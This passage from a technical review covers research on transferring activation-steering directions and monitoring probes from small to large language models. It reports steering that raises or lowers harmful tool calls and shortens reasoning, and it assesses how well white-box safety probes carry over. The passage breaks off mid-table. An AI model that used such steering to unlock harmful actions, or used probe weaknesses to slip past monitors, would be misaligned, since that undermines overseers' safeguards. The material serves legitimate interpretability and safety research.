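The final test used 40 other scenarios in five languages, with four responses per scenario in each language, for a total of 800 responses per condition. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the proposed calls were harmful. The table gives changes in the rate of harmful calls in percentage points. The source column shows the direction's effect in the smaller model.

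| Source and target | Aim | Target's rate without steering | Effect in source | Transferred direction in target | Native direction in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | Raise | 0.75% | +6.27 | +3.62 | +7.38 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | Raise | 0% | +76.51 | +76.01 | +0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Raise | 4.4% | +19.67 | +27.50 | +76.82 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | Lower | 18.6% | −6.01 | −7.65 | −2.76 |
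| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Lower | 48.4% | −26.51 | −35.15 | −29.92 |

The table has no row for lowering the rate in Qwen3.5 because neither model made any relevant calls on the questions used to choose the steering strength.

The last two columns aren't a fair comparison, because the researchers chose the strengths of the transferred and native directions separately. In Llama 3.1 70B, the native direction raised the rate by 76.82 points, but at twice the strength of the transferred one. At equal strength, it raised the rate by 45.75 points, compared with 27.50 for the transferred direction. In Ministral 3 14B, the native direction also did better at equal strength, raising the rate by 7.38 points and lowering it by 10.54. The transferred direction did better only at lowering the rate in the 70B model, by about five points, and the confidence interval for that difference barely excludes zero.

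The strong transfer result on Qwen3.5 27B is hard to interpret because the transferred direction was twice as strong as the native one, and the final test didn't include the native direction at the higher strength. The native direction may also have been poor, because the 27B model rarely makes harmful calls. Only four of the 2,560 responses used to choose the layer were harmful, and all four came from one group of related requests. A direction from a related model that makes harmful calls more often could help in this situation, but the experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the difference in strength.

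### Labels from a compressed copy

Bonás and colleagues dealt with a shortage of harmful examples in another way. They stored each source model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and collected responses from this compressed copy. In Qwen3.5 9B, harmful responses doubled from 28 to 56 out of about 700, and the number of scenarios that produced them rose from 7 to 15. In Ministral 3 8B, harmful responses rose from 98 to 188.

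The researchers used the copy only for the labels, computing z from its responses. They took h from the original model, run on the same prompts. In all three source models, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the direction from the original labels, and the effects of the two directions differed by at most 1.8 points.

The compressed copy therefore made little difference with a full set of examples, but it helped when examples were scarce. Bonás and colleagues repeatedly drew 8 of the 33 groups of related requests and tried to compute a direction for Qwen3.5 9B from those alone. With the original labels, this failed in 12.2% of draws because no language had requests with different harmful-call rates. Using labels from the copy reduced the failure rate to 1.1%. They didn't test how well directions from such small sets steer.

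Compression doesn't always increase the number of harmful responses. Llama 3.1 8B gave 459 before compression and 371 after. The experiments transferred only directions built with the original labels to the larger models, so they don't show what happens when a developer transfers directions built with labels from a compressed copy.

In the source models, a direction built from requests in one language usually changed behaviour in the other four. The full increase in harmful calls carried over to the other languages in Qwen3.5 9B, and about half of it did in Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, a direction pooled over all five languages also raised harmful calls in Arabic, which was not one of the five, but the Arabic test had only 11 scenarios.

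### What the tool-call directions represent

In the larger models, random directions applied at the same layer and strength as the transferred directions changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.63 points, so the results depend on the direction. Other controls cast doubt on whether the transferred directions are specific to harm.

For one of these controls, Bonás and colleagues shuffled the harmfulness labels among groups of requests and built a direction in the target from the shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1 70B, this direction raised harmful calls by 46.50 points, about as much as the native direction built from the correct labels (45.75) and more than the transferred direction at the same strength (27.50).

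A single shuffle can resemble the true labels by chance, especially with only 35 scenarios. Shuffled directions also had very different effects in other models. They produced no harmful calls in Qwen3.5 27B, left Ministral 3 14B almost unchanged, and lowered the rate in Llama 3.1 8B by 27 points. A likely explanation is that any weighted sum of these activations follows the main ways the requests differ, and some of those differences affect tool use whatever the labels are. Many shuffles would show how often shuffled directions affect tool use, but the researchers made only one per model. Until someone tests more, a large effect in the 70B model isn't good evidence that the small model's direction carried information about harm.

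Another control labeled responses by whether they contained any tool call, instead of by whether they were harmful. In the 70B model, steering along the resulting direction raised harmful calls by 41.38 points, and steering the opposite way lowered them by 28.41. In all three source models, this direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the harmfulness direction. The requests used to build both directions were all harmful, so the responses that called a tool were mostly the harmful ones. The transferred direction may therefore represent something like "act on the request instead of refusing". In Qwen3.5 27B, however, the tool-call direction raised harmful calls by only 19 points, far less than the transferred direction did.

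The size of the effects also depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 rated all 952 responses from the 70B model that contained a possible harmful call, and they disagreed on 59% of them. Steering with the transferred direction could raise the rate by 30.00 points or lower it by 38.62 using Claude's labels, compared with 11.38 and 12.38 using Grok's. The rate moved the same way under every judge's labels, but the estimates differ by a factor of about three, and no human checked the labels.

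General damage to the models doesn't seem to explain the changes. On 914 ordinary tasks that require a tool call, the transferred directions changed accuracy by between −2.19 and +0.11 points. But the main test only recorded the calls a model proposed, without running them. Bonás and colleagues ran tools, in simulated environments, only with the smaller source models. In those runs, the direction raised the share of tasks with a harmful action from 28.5% to 67.5% in Qwen3.5 9B, but the increase in Llama 3.1 8B was too small to distinguish from zero. Reversing the Llama direction clearly lowered the share, from 59.5% to about 42%. The effect of the transferred directions on completed actions in the larger models remains unknown.

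### Shorter reasoning in models with up to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko transferred a direction across the largest difference in size, from Qwen3-1.7B to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often recheck a result several times. The direction is meant to make them continue without rechecking.

Vitenko built it from one correct solution to a competition problem. The solution has 35 paragraph breaks after which the model starts to doubt itself, with words such as "Wait" or "But". At each break, the translation tool described earlier turned the activation into a written explanation, which ended with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed sentence predicting that the solution would continue. The tool then turned both versions back into activations, and their difference gave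 a direction:

δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

R is the network that reconstructs an activation from text. Vitenko scaled each of the 35 differences to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the result to length 1. During generation, the policy adds this direction at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

In the 1.7B model, steering cut generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On the harder MATH-500 set, it cut tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. For the transfer, Vitenko used 400 other questions from the MATH test set. A separate test had 128 problems from mathematics competitions.

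| Model | MATH: accuracy without steering | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy change | Competition: accuracy without steering | Competition: tokens saved | Competition: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 90.2% | 30.2% | −2.1 | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 97.8% | 31.9% | −0.1 | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 99.0% | 30.2% | −0.6 | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 99.2% | 35.1% | −0.8 | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

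The savings on the MATH questions are very similar, partly because of the tuning. For each larger model, Vitenko took the strengths that did little harm to accuracy on development questions and picked the one whose saving came closest to that of the 1.7B model. The result shows that every model has a strength with this effect, and that it also works on new questions. It doesn't show that the models are equally sensitive to the direction.

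The controls are the strongest in any of these experiments. The random source directions made the answers of the 8B and 30B models about 7% longer, and those of the 235B model 3.5% longer on development questions. The maps and the magnitude of the added vector therefore can't account for the shorter answers.

Vitenko also built native directions in the 8B and 30B models, which saved 26.7% and 25.9% of tokens, less than the transferred direction. Each native direction was the average activation before an ordinary paragraph minus the average before one that starts with "Wait", whereas the transferred direction came from edited explanations. In the source model, the "Wait" method had saved 26.8% of tokens on easy GSM8K questions, compared with 42.9% for the direction from edited explanations. The transferred direction therefore probably saved more because of how Vitenko made it, not because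 it came from a smaller model.

A fairer comparison uses the same method to build the direction in both models. The difference-of-averages direction that Vitenko built in the 1.7B model and mapped to the 8B model saved 22.0%, compared with 26.7% for the one built in the 8B model itself. By this measure, the transfer lost about a sixth of the effect.

Vitenko also tried the explanation recipe on the larger models' own activations, still using the small model's translation tool, with the fitted maps applied before and after it. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.958 and 0.950 with the directly mapped ones and saved the same share of tokens on development questions. Repeating the procedure on a larger model therefore offered little benefit.

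The tool was much less useful for reading the larger models. Vitenko looked at about 964 paragraph breaks where the small and large models were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the explanations captured this difference, those for the model more likely to express doubt should have contained more signs of it. The correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how Vitenko scored the explanations. The explanations mostly described the text itself.

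### The cost on hard problems

On the MATH questions, the transferred direction appears to reduce the larger models' accuracy very little. But these models answered 97.8–99.2% of the questions correctly without steering, so few of their checks can have been necessary. On competition problems, steering lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3.2 to 7.0 points and saved fewer tokens. The 235B model lost 5.6 points on these problems, compared with 0.8 on MATH.

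The small model's results were a better warning of this than the large models' own results on the easier questions. The small model lost 7.0 points on the competition problems, and its losses on MATH-500 rose steadily with difficulty, from nothing at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. A developer who saw these figures would have known to test the larger models on hard problems, but couldn't have predicted the size of the loss. The 8B model clearly lost less than the 1.7B model, but the data for the other two are too uncertain to tell whether they did.

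The transfer itself doesn't seem to cause the drop in score. A difference-of-averages direction found in the 8B model lowered its score on the competition problems by 2.4 points, and one mapped from the 1.7B model lowered it by 2.7. Steering probably removes some checks that would have corrected a mistake, although Vitenko's experiments don't rule out other kinds of damage.

Useful checks are rare. In 1,000 solutions by the 1.7B model, 1.8% of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41.4% left a right answer unchanged. Vitenko trained a probe to predict the useful checks, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84. But switching off the steering where the probe predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random places, and it saved fewer tokens. Using the probe did protect more useful checks, but it let through even more unnecessary ones.

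For easy questions, a developer may not need a steering vector. Telling the 1.7B model to be concise in its system prompt saved 34.9% of tokens on GSM8K with no measurable loss of accuracy. Steering saved about 11 percentage points more. Vitenko didn't try the prompt on the larger models, so it is unclear whether the transferred direction has any advantage over the prompt in those models.

Steered outputs can also serve as training data. Vitenko fine-tuned the 8B model on correct solutions it had written while steered. With no steering vector applied, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 MATH questions and lost 0.85 points of accuracy. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct solutions the model had written without steering barely reduced token use.

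### Predicting the larger model's response

In every model family tested, at least one direction from a smaller model changed a larger model's behaviour in the intended way. For Qwen3 and the three families that Bonás and colleagues studied, comparisons with random directions rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any direction would have had the same effect. All of these transfers were within a family, so they provide little evidence about whether a small model from one developer can be used to steer a large model from another.

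The size of the effect is harder to predict. In the tool-call experiments, a direction that worked well in a source model also worked well in its target. This does not show that the size carries over, because the researchers chose a new strength for each target and the models had different rates of harmful calls before steering. Under the instruction to refuse, Llama 3.1 8B made harmful calls in 54% of responses without steering, and the 70B model did so in 4%. Steering raised these rates by similar amounts, to 73% and 32%. The effects in the source models also did not predict the effects of native directions, which were weakest in Qwen3.5 27B and strongest in Llama 3.1 70B. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the larger model responded far more than the source did.

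All of the researchers used the target model before the final test, because they needed its activations or embeddings to fit a map. Bello and colleagues also looked for layers that worked in both models, while Bonás and colleagues chose each target's layer using labelled examples of that target's harmful responses. Lee and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths on the target, and Huang and colleagues set the strength for harmfulness by hand.

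Vitenko came closest to testing a prediction, by setting criteria for success before the final test on the MATH questions. The saving had to be within five points of the source model's, paragraphs of doubt had to fall by at least 85%, and the change in accuracy could be at most one point worse than the source's. All three larger models met these criteria. But before that test, Vitenko had tuned the steering strength for each model to match the source's saving on other questions, and the criteria didn't cover the competition problems.

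## Which layer and how strong: the settings that do and do not carry over

A fitted map gives the developer a direction for the large model, but not the layer at which to add it or the strength to use. Reusing the small model's values would avoid a search on the large one. The layer carries over roughly if the developer converts it to a relative depth. The strength carries over less reliably, even after the developer adjusts it to the size of the large model's activations.

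### Matching layers by depth

Vitenko intervened at about 70% depth, which was layer 20 of 28 in the source model and layers 26 of 36, 34 of 48 and 67 of 94 in the targets. This depth came from earlier work on the translation tool rather than from tuning. In the sweep on the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 (61–83% depth) worked about equally well, but the effect at layer 18 (50%) was too weak. The matching depth therefore only had to fall within a fairly wide range. Vitenko reports no such sweep for the 30B and 235B models, so the range could be different in those.

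In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted linear maps from a shallow model to a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They suggest that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is a reason to expect interventions to carry over at the same relative depth, but a good match between activations doesn't show where a steering vector has the most effect. Csordás et al. also found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, which may be why neighbouring late layers were interchangeable in Vitenko's sweep.

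The best depth also depends on the behaviour. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) recommends the middle third of the model, such as layer 14 or 16 of 32, after tests on about 15 tasks. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that, for factual completions, steering Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer had no effect, while steering at layer 22 of 26 worked. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compares four behaviours in three models. In the Llama model, the best layer was 10 for refusal and 20 for toxicity, and in the Qwen model these were reversed. Some of these choices mean little, because 71% of inputs moved in the wrong direction even at the best layer for refusal in Qwen. Still, a developer should take the relative depth from a sweep on the same behaviour, preferably in the same model family.

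### Matching layers by correlation or by probe

Chen and colleagues chose a layer in the small model and then looked for the most similar layer in the large one. They measured similarity with *SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which works as follows:

1. Run the same tokens through both models and record the activations at one layer of each.
2. In each model, keep only the directions in which the activations vary most.
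3. Find one direction in each model such that the activations' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. Repeat for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
4. Average the correlations.

Rotating either model's axes doesn't change the score, so the two models don't need to share a coordinate system. The method needs only a small sample of text, with no labels or generated responses.

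Bonás and colleagues chose the layer separately in each model. At every layer, they trained a probe to predict from the end of the prompt whether the response would contain a harmful tool call. They took the layer with the highest *balanced accuracy*, the average of the probe's accuracy on harmful responses and its accuracy on harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the layer they would have chosen by keeping relative depth equal across models.

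| Models | Method | Source layer | Target layer | Equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 160M | SVCCA | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | SVCCA | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 12 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | SVCCA | 20 of 26 (77%) | 33 of 42 (79%) | 32 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | Probe | 18 of 32 (56%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 36 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | Probe | 21 of 34 (62%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25 |
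| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Probe | 26 of 32 (81%) | 78 of 80 (98%) | 65 |

SVCCA selected a layer within one layer of equal depth for Gemma 2, the largest pair Chen and colleagues tested. The probes selected layers further from equal depth, some earlier and some later. In Llama 3.1 70B, they selected the second-to-last layer, which leaves only one later layer to process the change.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Only two of the 2,560 responses used to choose Qwen3.5 9B's layer were harmful, and both were to the same group of related requests. When Bonás and colleagues resampled the groups to estimate the uncertainty, about a third of the samples contained no harmful responses, so they couldn't compute balanced accuracy for those samples. They also didn't steer the targets at the equal-depth layers, so their results don't show whether the probes found better layers.

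### Reading well and steering well

Bonás and colleagues warn that the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the best one to steer. One of their controls shows that a probe can predict well but steer poorly. They took the selected probe in Qwen3.5 9B, which had a balanced accuracy of 97%, and turned its weights into a steering direction. Applied at the same layer and with the same length as the native direction, it produced harmful calls in 4 of 800 responses, compared with 609 of 796 for the native direction. However, this control varies the direction and not the layer, and the probe's accuracy is based on two harmful responses.

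Billa compared layers in Gemma 2 2B. A small trained network could recover the next item in a sequence, such as "Thursday" after three weekdays, from layer 5 with 91% accuracy. Billa also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation to see which word ranks highest. The correct word never ranked highest up to layer 15, but it did 60% of the time at layer 20.

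Across layers, the effect of steering correlated with the logit lens results, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 for five kinds of completion. Both tend to rise with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for that. An activation can therefore contain information well before the layers where adding a vector for it changes the output. The logit lens needs no training, so it takes little compute to narrow down the layers to try in a large model. However, Billa tested it on single-token answers, and it may be less useful for behaviours that don't depend on one particular word.

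The best layer to steer isn't always the one an SAE was trained on. For Llama 3.3 70B, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used an SAE trained at layer 50 (63% of the way up) but got better results by steering at layer 33 (41%). The researchers were looking for cases where the model corrects itself after steering, and they suspect that an earlier layer leaves more room for correction. A developer who wants the steering to last might prefer a later layer.

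### What a given strength means

Activations can be much longer in one model than in another, so adding a vector of the same length can have very different effects. If a typical activation has length 100 in the source model and 400 in the target, adding a vector of that same length at right angles to the activation changes its direction less in the target.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of an activation | 100 | 400 |
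| Added vector of length 50, relative to the activation | 50% | 12.5% |
| Change in the activation's direction | 27° | 7° |
| Vector length needed for a 27° change | 50 | 200 |

The change in direction matters because Llama, Qwen and similar models rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer processes it. Later layers in the target model therefore respond much more weakly to the same vector.

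Vitenko's scaling to the length of the current activation avoids this. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, instead reports strength relative to the average length at the layer:

η = |α| · m / r

Here α is the multiplier, m is the length of the steering vector before multiplication, and r is the average length of an unsteered activation. In the example, a vector of length 50 gives η = 0.5 in the source and 0.125 in the target.

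Bonás and colleagues scale by spread instead of length. They measure each activation's position along the steering direction d, u = h · d, and compute

σ = 1.4826 · median |u − median(u)|

The constant makes σ equal to the standard deviation when u follows a normal distribution. A strength of 4 moves the activation by 4σ. The same vector can be small relative to the activations' length but large relative to their spread along d. For example, if the target's activations have length 400 and a spread of 10 along d, adding a vector of length 40 changes them by a tenth of their length but moves them four standard deviations along d.

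The spread also depends on the text used to measure it. Bonás and colleagues used harmful requests for the source models and harmless ones for the targets, so a strength of 4 in Llama 3.1 8B is not quite in the same units as a strength of 4 in the 70B version.

Chen and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a target value in their experiments on the language of responses:

h′ = h + (z − h · v) v

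The intervention sets the activation's component along the unit vector v to z, its average on text in the desired language. The value of z was recomputed in the larger model. This step requires example text but no trial responses. With vectors transferred from Gemma 2 2B, the 9B model answered in German 83% of the time and in French 69%, but in Greek only 4%.

The formula doesn't always give a good strength, even without a transfer. A native French vector worked 83% of the time in the 2B model but only 9% in the 9B model, where the transferred vector did far better. The map can't have caused this failure, because the native vector never passed through it. Testing a range of strengths would show whether z was the problem.

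### Tuned strengths still differ

Scaling by activation length did not remove all the differences between models. Vitenko's tuning gave a strength of 1.0 in the source model, 0.75 in the 8B and 30B models, and 1.5 in the 235B model, so a developer who extrapolated from the three smaller models would have chosen too low a strength for the largest. Choosing too high a strength is also risky, because 39% of the 235B model's outputs ran to the token limit at a strength of 2, a kind of failure that Vitenko attributes to loops.

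The difference between 0.75 and 1.0 may mean little, because savings can change slowly with strength. On the MATH questions, raising the strength in the 1.7B model from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the saving only from 29.8% to 32.2%, while the accuracy loss grew from 1.6 to 3.1 points. When the saving changes this little, small random differences in its measurement can determine which strength looks best.

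In the experiments on harmful tool calls, Bonás and colleagues tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction and selected these:

| Family | Aim | Source | Target, transferred direction | Target, native direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Raise | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 | Raise | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Raise | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ministral 3 | Lower | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
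| Llama 3.1 | Lower | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The source and target had the same selected strength in three of the five cases. But each step on this scale doubles the strength, so the best strengths could differ considerably even where the selected values match. For Qwen3.5, 8 was the highest strength tested, and either model might have done better with a higher one. In Ministral 3, the source's strength was half the target's for raising harmful calls and a quarter of it for lowering them.

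The last two columns compare directions in the same model, at the same layer and on the same scale, yet the selected strengths differ in three cases. A developer therefore cannot assume that a strength that works for one direction will work for another in the same model.

Reversing a direction also requires retuning its strength. In Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko's direction shortened reasoning at a strength of 1. At −1, more than half of the outputs reached the token limit, while −0.25 was enough to nearly double the number of paragraphs expressing doubt.

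A setting that hardly matters in the small model is a better candidate for reuse. Vitenko started steering after 256 tokens in every model. In the 1.7B model, delays from 0 to 1,024 tokens gave savings of 44–52%, with no consistent effect on accuracy. Vitenko didn't test other delays in the larger models.

### Choosing the strength on the target

Both teams first ruled out strengths that did too much damage, but they chose differently among the rest.

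Vitenko accepted a strength if accuracy on development questions fell by at most one percentage point and the share of outputs reaching the token limit at most doubled. Among the accepted strengths, Vitenko chose the one whose saving was closest to the source's 48.8% on these questions, even if the larger model could save more at another strength.

Bonás and colleagues allowed accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks to drop by up to five points, and malformed, cut-off, unparseable or repetitive responses to increase by up to the same amount. Among the strengths within these limits, they chose the smallest whose effect on the number of valid, state-changing tool calls was within one standard error of the largest effect. This avoids a stronger intervention when the extra effect could be noise. If no strength helped, they recorded 0.

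Each search required many responses from the target:

- **Vitenko:** 400 questions with two to four solutions each, or 800 to 1,600 full solutions for every strength tested.
- **Bonás and colleagues:** 6,398 responses per target. Of these, 4,760 were to harmful requests: 340 for each of 12 signed strengths and two unsteered baselines. The rest checked legitimate tool use.

The corresponding search in each source model took 11,990 responses, but it covered two directions. Tuning the target took slightly more responses per direction than tuning the source, and those responses came from a larger model.

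Even with this many responses, the damage remains uncertain. Bonás and colleagues checked accuracy on 86 tool-use tasks at this stage, so a loss of four correct answers was still acceptable. On Vitenko's 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.7B model's change in accuracy was about plus or minus three points, which exceeds the one-point limit for the larger models.

Raj tested how well such limits hold up within a single model. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Raj chose a layer for each of seven behaviours, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping lost accuracy within a limit. The limit applied to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval on each of three benchmarks, which is stricter than applying it to the estimate itself. Raj then tested the same settings on new questions.

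The effects on behaviour were consistent across the two sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But with an accuracy limit of one point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings both kept a clear effect and met the limit again, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Some of the failures at one point probably reflect random variation, since the interval had to meet a very tight limit twice. Even so, passing a strict limit in the small model is only weak evidence that a strength will pass in the large one.

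### What to reuse and what to tune again

To choose a layer, a developer can start at the relative depth that worked for the same behaviour in the source model and try a few layers on either side. The developer can also use SVCCA to find candidates before generating anything with the large model. If the first results are weak, the developer should widen the search, because the best layer may be far from the matching depth.

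The source's strength, converted to the target's scale, is only a guide to the middle of the range to test. The range should extend above that value and well below it. A developer has to tune the strength again for each new direction, for each sign, and after changing the layer. The developer also has to use the target's own responses to set the limit on damage.

Sometimes no strength keeps the loss of accuracy within the allowed limit. When Vitenko mapped a difference-of-averages direction from the 1.7B model into the 30B model, every strength tested lowered accuracy on the development questions by at least 1.9 points. The setting Vitenko had chosen for that direction in the 1.7B model also lowered accuracy by an estimated 1.9 points, but the limit for that model was two points.

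## Probes trained on one model and applied to another

A developer can apply a small model's probe to a larger model by first using a fitted affine map to convert the larger model's activations into the small model's activation space. To avoid needing a map, the developer can instead train the probe from the start on how close each text's activation is to those of a fixed set of example texts.

### Mapping activations down to the old probe

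Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to Pythia 160M, using the downward half of their stitch. They tested the probes on eight datasets, each with a yes/no question about a text. The only activations they collected from the larger model to build the transferred probes were those on the web text used to fit the stitch.

The experiments used two kinds of probe. A dense probe uses the whole activation. A sparse probe uses only the 1 to 50 SAE features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples. To apply a sparse probe to the 160M model, the researchers mapped that model's activation into the small model's activation space, ran the small model's SAE on the result and read the strengths of the same features.

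On average, the transferred dense probe was about as accurate on the 160M model as a dense probe trained there. The transferred sparse probes did better than probes on random features for most datasets, but they were weak on code and language. Retraining them on the larger model, with the same features, fixed this weakness and made them almost as accurate as probes that used the larger model's own SAE. A GPT-2 pair gave similar results.

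Retraining the probe's weights restored its accuracy, so the mapped features must still have separated the two classes, but at strengths that didn't suit the old weights. The text used to fit the map may have caused this mismatch. Chen and colleagues used mostly English web pages, and their steering vectors for response languages transferred better for languages that were more common in those pages. If the text is the cause, a developer could improve the transfer by also fitting the map on unlabelled text of the kind the probe will monitor.

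Both Pythia models are tiny, so the good result for dense probes is weak evidence that such probes would transfer to a model with tens of billions of parameters.

### Describing a text by its angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They build on relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer chooses k anchor texts and runs them through both models. For any other text x, the developer then computes the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation:

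s(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

r(x) = [ s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ)) ]

The list r(x) has k numbers regardless of the model's width, and each position refers to the same anchor text in every model. A probe trained on the source model's lists can therefore score the target model's lists without any change.

Suppose each activation has two numbers in the source model and three in the target model. The two anchors are a request for a bread recipe and a question about how to pick a lock.

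| Text | Source activation | Target activation | Angles in source | Angles in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1: bread recipe | (2, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | | |
| Anchor 2: picking a lock | (0, 3) | (3, 0, 0) | | |
| How to disable a burglar alarm | (2, 5) | (4, 1, 2) | 68°, 22° | 64°, 29° |
| How to make pizza dough | (4, 1) | (1, 1, 4) | 14°, 76° | 19°, 76° |

The two models' activations aren't comparable, but their angles to the anchors are similar. For example, a probe might subtract the angle to anchor 2 from the angle to anchor 1 and raise an alarm if the result is positive. It scores the alarm question 46 and the pizza question −62 in the source model, and 35 and −57 in the target, so it makes the same decisions in both. A real probe learns a weight for every anchor from labelled examples. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for questions about trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.

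The method needs no map because rotating a model's axes or multiplying all its activations by the same positive number doesn't change any angle. But it requires a closer match between the models than an affine map does. An affine map can correct for stretching in some directions or a constant shift in all the activations, both of which change the angles. Anchored probes transfer only if any two texts are about as similar to each other in one model as in the other.

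Bakker and Louizos tested this agreement by hiding which anchor was which, then using the angles among the anchors to match 600 of them between two models. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. The agreement was much stronger within a model family. On one of the two safety datasets, they correctly matched 46.8% of the anchors between models from the same family and 5.3% between models from different families.

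### Joining all the layers

A probe on angles from a single layer still requires the developer to pick matching layers in the two models. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by joining the activations from all L layers end to end:

g(x) = [ h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x) ]

They then compute the angles between these long vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the probe still receives only one angle per anchor. The cosine behind each angle is

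Σ hₗ(x) · hₗ(a) / (|g(x)| |g(a)|)

with the sum running over the layers. Since the layers aren't rescaled first, those with longer activations have more influence.

Joining all the layers avoids having to choose one, but doesn't clearly make the probe better. When Bakker and Louizos chose a single layer using validation data from the source models, the transferred probes had AUROCs of 86.4% and 82.0% on the two safety datasets and 78.5% on mathematics. With all layers joined, the AUROCs were 86.4%, 83.6% and 78.0%.

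With this approach, the developer has to train a new probe on the source model's angles, whereas the mapping approach can reuse an existing ordinary probe. To prepare the target model, the developer only has to run the anchor texts.

### How much performance anchored probes keep

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of monitoring:

- **Trivia:** Just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probe predicts either the option the model will choose or the correct option. The questions come from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU, each with two or four options.
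- **Safety:** The model replies to prompts from the BeaverTails or Toxic-chat dataset, and the probe predicts whether a separate classifier, Llama Guard, will label the reply unsafe.
- **Mathematics:** After 128 tokens of a solution to a problem from the MATH dataset, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

The trivia and safety experiments used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the mathematics experiments used four models with 4 to 12 billion. Each model served in turn as the target. Most of these transfers are between models from different developers, which the steering experiments on larger models didn't include.

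The table gives AUROC in percent, with the trivia figures averaged over the six versions of the datasets. "Average source" is the mean over probes from all the other models. "Selected source" is the probe that did best on the other source models, chosen without labels from the target.

| Task | Native ordinary probe | Native anchored probe | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source |
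|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: the model's choice | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Trivia: the correct option | 93.4 | 93.7 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Safety: BeaverTails | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Safety: Toxic-chat | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

Bakker and Louizos report the share of the native anchored probe's advantage over guessing that remains after transfer. For mathematics, this share is (78.0 − 50) / (81.8 − 50) = 88%. The selected probes kept 99% of the advantage for the model's choice, 91% for the correct option and 85% for safety.

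These percentages apply only if the developer has labelled data for several source models and can select among them. A developer with a single small model should expect results closer to those of the average source, which kept about 76% of the advantage for safety and 79% for mathematics. Much of the difference in safety comes from one poor source, Mistral 7B, whose probes averaged 66.4% on the other models. Probes from each of the other five sources averaged at least 82%.

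A control shows that the anchors are necessary. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can score the other's activations directly. On trivia, these copied probes averaged 48.0%, no better than guessing, while anchored probes averaged 94.0%. On safety, copied probes averaged 49.7%, while anchored probes reached 82–90% in three of the four tests but only 42.9% in the fourth, which applied a BeaverTails probe from Mistral to Llama.

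Anchored probes also transferred fairly well to new datasets. A probe trained on MATH scored 70.5% when applied to a different model on the easier GSM8K problems, while an ordinary probe tested on a new dataset but on its original model scored 63.0%. The safety results depended on the direction of transfer. Probes applied to a new model scored 79.6% when moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, but only 65.1% in the reverse direction.

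### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

Most of these models are similar in size. Bakker and Louizos tested a large size difference in only one experiment, which used three Llama 3 models and two-option MMLU questions. The probes predicted the correct option, and the experiment did not select among sources. Each row of the table shows where a probe came from, and each column the AUROC on the model that used it.

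| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
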